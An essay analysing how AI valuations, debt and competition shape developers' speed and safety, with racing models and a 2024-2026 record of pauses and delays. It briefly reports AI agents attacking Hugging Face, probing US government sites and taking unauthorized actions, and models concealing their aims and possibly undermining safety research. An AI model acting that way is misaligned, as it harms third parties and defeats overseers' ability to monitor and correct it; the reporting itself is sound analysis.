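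Underpricing is more plausible when lenders rely on a guarantee or a customer's credit rating. A rate of 7% may be reasonable while Microsoft is paying CoreWeave, but too low for the last two years of a loan that outlasts its contracts. Van Nieuwerburgh also cites early evidence that some firms make data-center mortgages to resell them, which gives those firms less reason to check whether the borrower can pay.

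Lenders may also be missing the harm AI could do to their other borrowers. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), another BIS bulletin, examined business development companies, a type of private credit fund. These funds had lent about $115 billion to software firms, which could lose some customers to AI. Yet the funds charged these firms no more interest than other borrowers, and the extra interest that lenders demanded for risk had recently shrunk.

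Today's higher interest rates also came too late to affect projects that companies have already financed, so if cheap debt led to malinvestment, it did so when the companies signed the loans. For example, a lender that accepted 9.6% from CoreWeave before yields rose to 15% charged less than the market later demanded, and CoreWeave has probably spent the money.

The January BIS bulletin found that AI share prices had risen much further than debt prices seemed to justify. Shareholders and lenders could both be right. Uncertainty can raise the value of shares, as Pástor and Veronesi argued, but lenders have nothing to gain from it.

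Higher borrowing costs do not yet show that the leading companies will run short of money. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first obstacle to growth in computing power. But in late October, Krugman's *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (2026) predicted that companies would postpone or cancel many announced projects, partly because lenders were "getting cold feet".

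The strongest companies can sell shares instead of borrowing. Rike and Buchanan report that Alphabet announced an $85 billion share sale and that Meta planned to issue $95 billion of new shares. On Minsky's account, replacing debt with equity makes a crisis less likely. It also makes the pace of building depend more on share prices, which may be inflated, and less on lenders, who have become harder to convince.

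## Why high valuations might speed developers up, or slow them down

A developer that can sell $80 billion of shares does not need a bank loan to build its next data center. It could use the money to train a stronger model sooner or to spend another six months testing its current one, and a high valuation gives it reasons to do either.

### Pressure to move faster

A high valuation lets a developer raise money cheaply and buy more computing power, which shortens training and lets researchers run more experiments. Where chips and electricity are scarce, though, an overvalued developer may only outbid its rivals for them.

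A high valuation can also reflect investors' expectation that the leading developer will collect most of the industry's profits. If so, coming second is worth much less than coming first, and each developer has more reason to hurry.

Fixed payments make delay expensive. Suppose a developer owes $8 billion a month for computing power and earns $6 billion a month. If it has $12 billion in the bank, it will run out of money in six months, so it cannot hold back a profitable new model for long. With $120 billion, it could last five years, so it could hold the model back for longer.

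The developer must also grow fast enough to justify its share price. If investors require a 12% annual return, a three-month delay to all of a company's future earnings reduces its value by about 2.8% (1 − 1/1.12^0.25). For Anthropic, that is about $49 billion at the higher estimate of its first-day value, $1.76 trillion. Managers who care about next year's share price, like the short-horizon managers in Stein's model, would be especially reluctant to accept such a loss.

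But a more valuable company also has more to lose in a disaster. Shareholders gain from the three-month delay if it lowers the chance of losing the whole company by more than about 2.8 percentage points. That threshold is the same for a company worth $10 billion.

### Reasons for a valuable company to be careful

A developer with enough cash doesn't need to release a model early, as in the example of the developer with $120 billion. But developers usually spend the cash on long contracts for computing power, so a boom that lets them delay a release at first can make it harder to delay later, when they have to keep up the payments.

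A valuable company may also avoid risks that could destroy it. The best-known evidence comes from banking. When competition is weak, a bank's charter, its license to operate, is valuable because it brings years of high profits. The owners lose those profits if the bank fails, which gives them a reason to avoid risk. But deposit insurance at a fixed price encourages risk-taking, because the owners keep the gains from a gamble while the insurer bears much of the loss.

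Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether losing charter value had led American banks to take more risk. A 1988 working paper by Keeley with the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, Keeley measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts, which is much like Tobin's q. Keeley found that as competition eroded charter values, banks took more risk with their assets and held less capital to absorb losses. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results.

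The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. A bank with a valuable charter could keep its profits by staying solvent, but a developer may have to stay ahead of its rivals to keep its value. A cautious developer can also lose everything in a catastrophe that a rival causes. If a bubble accounts for half of a company's share price, managers who know this have only the other half to protect in the long run. A failing company has even less to protect and may gamble, and this risk matters more after a crash.

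Reputation also gives developers a reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that releasing risky models could damage users' trust, so a developer's long-term interest in safety may be stronger than short-term competition suggests. It also reports a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

### When a larger prize changes the decision

Suppose a developer can spend $6 billion to speed up, which adds 5 percentage points to its chance of winning a prize and 2 points to its chance of losing everything. For simplicity, assume that what it could lose is worth as much as the prize.

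| | Prize of $100 billion | Prize of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of winning | +$5 billion | +$15 billion |
| Greater chance of losing everything | −$2 billion | −$6 billion |
| Expected gain before the cost | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Expected gain after the $6 billion cost | −$3 billion | +$3 billion |

The developer holds back at $100 billion and speeds up at $300 billion, with the turning point at $200 billion. If speeding up instead added 6 percentage points to its own risk of losing everything, the added risk would outweigh the better odds, and the developer would hold back however large the prize.

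The size of the prize matters here because the cost of speeding up stays at $6 billion. If the boom also tripled the price of chips and engineers, that cost would rise to $18 billion, and the developer would hold back with a $300 billion prize, just as it did with a $100 billion prize.

The developer's calculation leaves out harm to other people. If a disaster would cost outsiders $1 trillion, an extra 2-point risk costs them $20 billion on average. At a prize of $300 billion, the developer would impose that cost on them to gain $3 billion for itself. If it had to pay for the expected harm, it would hold back until the prize reached about $867 billion. A higher valuation can therefore expose outsiders to a danger they would otherwise have avoided, even though their possible losses have not changed.

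If the prize is really worth $100 billion and a bubble makes it look worth $300 billion, the developer speeds up only if its managers believe the market valuation, focus on the short term, or could not otherwise have raised the $6 billion.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar role for fixed costs in a model of two rivals that can each deploy a superhuman AI. Each prefers to deploy first once the value of the AI exceeds

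I/((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the fixed cost of deployment, S is the share of the value that goes to the rival that did not deploy, and π is the chance that the AI is safe. If deployment costs $50 billion, the loser gets 10% and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the threshold is about $78 billion.

The cost of a disaster does not appear in the formula, because both rivals suffer equally whichever one deploys. If a disaster would cost each rival $200 billion, deploying is profitable in expectation only if the AI is worth more than $125 billion. Between $78 billion and $125 billion, each would deploy at an expected loss because letting the other go first would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A bubble that raised the AI's apparent value from $60 billion to $100 billion could push both rivals into it.

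This result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway. If the rival would wait too, waiting would reduce the danger for both.

### Three developers in a race

Researchers studied the risk from competition long before the current boom. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that can give up some safety to improve their chances of building the first powerful AI. In the model, adding more teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

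Greater "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, can do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs so that every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0.4 values a rival's safe victory at 0.6. Because the value of winning is fixed, the model can show the effect of a wider gap between winning and losing, but not of a larger prize overall.

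*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Slower capability research allows more safety research before each new level of capability, but it also keeps imperfectly safe models in use for longer.

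A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its existing business and one also wins a commercial prize. A developer a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
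|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, which maximizes the developers' combined payoff, they accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the risk summed over time) by at least 0.25 percentage points. Racing developers require a reduction of about 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

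The hazard externality arises because each developer counts only its own losses. If three developers are worth $1 trillion each and one of them raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is $10 billion for that developer and $20 billion for the other two combined. The developer therefore ignores two-thirds of the damage to the industry and all the damage to everyone else.

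Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. If developers already count the full hazard from their own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%, so the contest's average share of the gap is 65%. The other cause is the hazard externality, meaning that developers don't count that full hazard. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to the prize. If Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the more important cause.

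Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that developers would race at that pace. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the model, which estimates how much longer the period would last under a common rule if the other assumptions were right. The common rule leaves out harm to the public, which would favor going even slower, and benefits to customers, which could favor going faster.

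### If every payoff grew tenfold

In Gan's model, a developer chooses its speed to maximize

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, r is the discount rate, T is the developer's arrival date, Π is the prize, p is its chance of winning the prize, and B is the value of its existing business. The first term is the chance that no catastrophe occurs, and the second reduces the value of later payoffs.

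If a boom multiplied both Π and B by ten, the payoff from every speed would rise tenfold, so the best speed and the race would stay the same. Unlike the earlier example, the model has no fixed cost that becomes easier to justify as valuations rise.

Whether developers speed up or slow down depends on the size of the prize relative to the existing businesses. Gan varies this ratio while holding the effect of a head start constant.

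| Prize compared with the value of each developer's existing business | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 49% |
| Three times as large | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 95%, the maximum | 81% |

A bubble would thus speed up the race if it inflated hopes of future dominance more than the value of existing businesses. That seems likely for a company such as Anthropic, whose share price depends mainly on earnings many years away. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, by contrast has a large older business to protect. However, the developers in Gan's model are all identical, so it does not cover a race between two such different companies.

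High valuations could also fund more competitors. Gan calculates that when the prize is worth three times as much as each existing business, two developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend the maximum of 95%. This calculation assumes that the total danger at a given speed stays the same as developers join. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, individual developers may slow down, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

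Cheaper capital also lowers the discount rate, so developers can be more patient. Halving the 3% annual rate that Gan assumes would lower the hazard reduction that racing developers demand for a month's delay only slightly, from about 8.3 to 7.9 percentage points. But investors may require higher returns from AI companies, and a fall from 12% to 8% a year would lower the demanded reduction by a full percentage point. These figures leave out the extra chips that cheap capital could buy, because computing power grows at a fixed rate in Gan's model.

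### Whether rivals would slow down too

A rich developer might choose to slow down on its own, but in Gan's model this reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one developer slows to the speed the rule would set, the other two only cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring.

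If all three developers raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, partly because they respond by racing harder. Under a common rule, the same increase would lower it to 4%.

These developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot later slow down in response to a rival slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety.

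The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how much progress raises profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress at top speed raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. The two important levels of yearly risk are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Suppose α is 12% a year, β is 8% and g is one-half. If racing carries a risk below 2% a year, companies that start level cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing ahead. Between 2% and 6%, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 6%, they can sustain a safe pace but not an unconditional race, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

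Doubling all profits would not change these results, because the formulas contain only growth rates, but greater optimism about growth would. If companies came to believe that their own progress raised profits by 16% a year instead of 12%, the two risk levels would rise to 4% and 8%. At a risk of 3%, companies that could previously have kept to a safe pace would now race.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two companies that choose when to stop development for good. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster, a company whose rival stands still gains by continuing. If the chance of disaster is 4%, it gains by stopping, whether it earns $1 billion or $100 billion a year. AI valuations depend heavily on expected growth, so the danger in these models comes from managers who share the market's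 optimism about growth, not from the size of the valuation.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, as in Gan's model, a lower discount rate makes a safe pace easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so they cannot use the information to reward a rival's restraint. Real developers can respond to one another, but they may not learn about a rival's strongest model until its release.

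Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, investors who keep struggling developers in the race may add to the danger. But players in a simplified game do not have a company's shareholders, regulators or reputation to consider.

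### More money for each developer

A boom gives developers more to spend on both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies divide limited resources between the two as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance that AGI causes a disaster depends on the size of the market.

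When fewer than a critical number of companies are racing to build AGI, they expect to benefit from achieving it, and extra resources make disaster less likely because the companies can afford more safety as well as more speed. Above that number, extra resources make disaster more likely, and companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Cheap capital could therefore make a race among a few developers safer and a crowded race more dangerous. A boom that also attracts new developers could push the industry past the critical number.

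The effect of cheaper computing power is also uncertain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, among similar competitors, raising the price of computing power improves safety only if extra spending increases performance faster than it increases safety. If extra spending increases safety faster, cheaper computing power would improve safety. Nobody has established which case applies to frontier models.

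The paper also finds that subsidizing a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes the race safer, while subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful often makes the race more dangerous. An inflated share price works much like a subsidy, paid by shareholders who overpay. When investors favor a developer with a better safety record than its competitors, the effect therefore depends on how much better that record is.

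### Models without a bubble

None of these racing models includes a bubble. Their prizes are what the winner actually receives, and their authors chose the numbers for illustration or to fit a scenario. The models can show how developers might respond to a larger prize or cheaper resources, but not how much of the present pace comes from overpriced shares.

*General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) shows how a bubble can form around a technology such as electricity or computing even when investors are rational and expect the bubble to collapse, but it does not model a race or a choice about safety. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests that prices may be high without a bubble because investors buy AI shares as insurance against runaway AI progress that would take away their other income. Extinction risk weakens this motive because the shares would be worthless if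 nobody survived.

A bubble gives developers a reason to hurry that a lasting rise in value does not, because the cheap money may disappear. If the bubble has a 10% chance of bursting each year, a three-month delay carries about a 2.6% chance that it will burst before the developer sells its next shares. For a developer that would fail without that money, this risk nearly doubles the expected loss from the delay, which would otherwise be 2.8% of the developer's value. A developer that has already raised all it needs can ignore this risk.

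## What developers have done under market pressure

AI developers rarely explain how they choose a release date. Outsiders learn about it mostly from employees, journalists and company announcements. The record for 2024 and 2025 mostly shows hurried testing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately paused some of their work.

### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before the conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a date its leaders had set, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

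In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine newer models, after giving them six months with GPT-4. Some had less than a week with its o3 model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be partly true, since a week of automated testing can cover more than a month of manual testing.

Developers have released some models before publishing safety documents for them, or without publishing any. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no equivalent document, saying it was not a frontier model.

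These reports are clearer evidence of pressure from rivals than of pressure from share prices. When OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, investors valued the company at well under a tenth of what Anthropic was worth when it went public. Google's document was also late, even though Google did not need investors' money.

### Permission to relax if rivals do

In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model with dangerous abilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For "critical" abilities, the promise also covers development. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

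When OpenAI updated its safety framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its own framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, saw little sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors sped ahead.

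The argument for these clauses is that once one dangerous model is available, a second adds less danger. But the clauses also tie each developer's standards to those of its least careful rival. They don't refer to share prices, but a boom could trigger them by funding a careless newcomer. They could also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep to a safe pace partly because each knows the other would respond if it sped up.

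### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents undergoing a safety evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its research. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

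In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said its largest planned run was still on hold and that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so monitoring $1 billion of work would cost about $200 million more.

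OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while investors wanted faster growth. 刘 (2026), in the Chinese news outlet Yicai's article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic. The pause is evidence against the simplest claim, that a developer under financial pressure will never slow down.

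However, the pause is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's reason for the pause, and some online commenters suspected that developers would start to use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that, after two incidents reported in late July, it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one of the incidents, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model had taken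 unauthorized actions.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to show fast progress. But another dangerous incident could have spoiled a share sale, so a pause could also have made commercial sense.

A chip shortage could also make a pause cheaper. By September 11, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Around the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might seek a joint pause with its rivals. If the chips used for training can also serve customers, a developer that pauses training can immediately use them to earn more revenue.

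### A call to slow down

On the weekend of September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower AI progress. He acknowledged that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. He argued for slowing down now because AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since about the summer, and because he feared that within 6–12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

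Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek agreements with China. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators. The other steps required cooperation, which he said would let developers slow down without losing their commercial advantage.

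In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. If they earn much less than the employees working beside them, they may eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check.

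On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. Within hours, it paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to need more pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later, it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

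### Two resignations

Developers also faced pressure from their own staff. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. Anthropic gave its fullest answer to its critics in a second essay by Amodei in November.

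David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI handled safety. But neither resignation shows whether share prices, competition or the leaders' own beliefs caused the problems. People who leave may also be more worried than typical staff.

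Losing researchers can push a company toward caution, because frontier developers compete for a small number of them. It can also leave the company with fewer people who will object next time.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. In it, the company warned investors about catastrophic risks and told them that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company also warned that misbehavior by these models could undermine that research or affect the training of later models. The models have also become better at concealing their aims, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline".

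In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal business. Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so what they emphasize is an imperfect guide to what managers believe. Still, shareholders who bought after reading this one had reason to expect fast automation.

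They have little power to insist on it. Anthropic describes three protections for its managers:

- **Founders' share.** A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders therefore win such a vote even if every other shareholder opposes them.
- **Trust.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule it together.
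- **Public-benefit status.** Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's arrangement with those of other technology companies and the New York Times. Anthropic's public-benefit duty is less common, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests it could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The duty is hard for outsiders to enforce because Delaware law lets shareholders, but not the public, sue over it.

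Under these arrangements, shareholders cannot easily replace managers for either delaying a model or rushing it. The share price still matters to a company that pays staff in shares and may need to sell more of them to meet its commitments for computing power. The founders' wealth depends on it too, since they also hold ordinary shares. A manager in Stein's model could therefore be safe from dismissal and still care about next year's price.

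### The November delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this stage will now start in January instead of November and that current products are unaffected. Anthropic will use the time to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

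Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group came from teams that build and run its models. Anthropic might extend the pause on the model's release if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

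In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would limit how quickly developers could use AI to build better AI, and pace frontier development as a whole. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He suggested that developers wait perhaps 60–90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

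The gap between 14 days and 60–90 days roughly shows how much caution Anthropic is willing to adopt alone. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is about 6–12% of that. His proposed limit on automated AI research is also in tension with the prospectus, in which such research is central to the business. A law could resolve this tension by slowing rivals too.

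### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If the shares had still been trading close to their first-day closing price, the rise added about $120 billion to the company's value, or $90 billion using the lower estimate of its first-day value.

If the shares had instead fallen by 7% because of the delay, every developer would have had a reason to hurry. Managers would have learned that a six-week delay out of caution could cost shareholders $120 billion, make new capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. OpenAI, which was also preparing to list, would have had a reason to avoid a similar announcement.

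Economists study such reactions with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract the expected move from the actual one:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and a and b come from the share's earlier behavior. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market rises by 1%, a 7% rise in the share includes an abnormal return of 5.5%.

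Researchers usually estimate a and b from months of data. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days, too few for a useful estimate. If their daily moves had a standard deviation of about 5%, the shares would rise or fall by 7% or more on about one day in six without any special news. Nolan also reported only the opening price, and shares can lose some of an opening gain by the end of the day.

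Other news could have moved the price that morning. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts dismissed parts as exaggerated. Investors might have bought the shares because they believed the rumors, or because they were relieved that no incident had caused the delay. The essay also contained several pieces of news, including the staff moves and the proposed laws, which might help Anthropic if they slowed its rivals.

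Safety alone also seems unlikely to explain a rise this large. With a required return of 12%, delaying all future earnings by six weeks would lower the company's value by about 1.3%. For a net gain of 7%, the delay would have had to raise the company's chance of survival by about 8%. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. If investors shared that view and considered no other risk to the company's survival, they would have had to believe that a six-week delay removed between a quarter and three-quarters of the danger.

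A single announcement is too little evidence to show whether investors mildly punish caution. If the true effect was a fall of 1.3% and the shares normally moved by 5% a day, researchers would need more than 100 similar announcements for an 80% chance of detecting it. The one-day rise is therefore consistent with investors rewarding caution, ignoring it or mildly punishing it, though it makes it less likely that a short delay causes a very large fall.

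Investors can also react badly when a developer seems to be falling behind. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in promotional material. Managers could have taken this as a reason to catch up with OpenAI faster or to check their products more carefully.

### Caution, business or gesture

Amodei presents the delay as a sacrifice to meet a higher standard. He argues that careful developers can start a "race to the top", because recruits and customers favor responsible companies, which leads rivals to copy them. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for this reason.

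The staff moves support this reading better than the delay does. Karpf mentions entry-level salaries of around $400,000 at Anthropic, so 100 people would cost at least $40 million a year. That is small for the company, but people who can build a frontier model are scarce, and taking them off that work could hurt the company far more than paying their salaries does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to the November essay, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes, though not always, makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing. His larger objection is that a company racing to build superintelligence makes its rivals race too, even if it also improves their safety standards.

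*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor opinion piece about the September essay, suggests a commercial motive, because a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. If each new model costs $10 billion to train, a developer that replaces its model every four months spends $30 billion a year, while one that waits six months spends $20 billion. But a developer that waits alone could lose customers to a rival with a better model. A profit-seeking developer might therefore call for everyone to slow down while doing little alone, though a sincere developer that feared a less careful rival might do the same.

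Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the wait, and much of the lost work can be done in another order or made up later. If Anthropic's earnings were delayed by as little as its capabilities, the delay would cost shareholders less than 0.1% of the company's value, giving them almost no reason to punish it.

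That estimate covers speed but not how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks of better security could be valuable even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. Anthropic's behavior in January should be better evidence. If it keeps the staff on safety work and delays again when its tests are unsatisfactory, the first reading becomes more plausible. If it starts on time whatever the tests find, the delay was closer to a gesture. Lower spending on computing power, without more spending on safety, would favor the business explanation.

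### Why the record cannot isolate share prices

Developers have sometimes hurried and sometimes slowed down, but valuation is only one of several possible causes. Within the same month, a more capable model can raise its developer's valuation, push rivals to respond, alarm the developer's staff and persuade governments that their country must stay ahead. If testing then gets shorter, a researcher who looked only at share prices could blame them for what the other changes caused.

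In September, President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, Condon reports. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Both men might hold these views even if AI share prices were low.

Comparing developers helps a little, because they depend on investors to different degrees.

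| Developer | Dependence on investors | Examples from the record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, with large operating losses and plans to list | Tests of about a week in 2024; two training pauses and a postponed release in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Private until November 2026, then listed under its founders' control | A pause of several weeks in summer 2026; a delay of at least six weeks after listing |
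| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed and highly profitable | A model card about three weeks late in 2025 |

The examples do not neatly fit the order we would expect if dependence on investors were the main cause of haste, with Google DeepMind clearly the most careful and OpenAI the least. But there are only three companies, and they differ in size, leadership and the danger of their models. Public pauses are also a poor measure of care, because an extra month of quiet testing attracts no attention, and a developer that pauses after an accident may have been careless before it.

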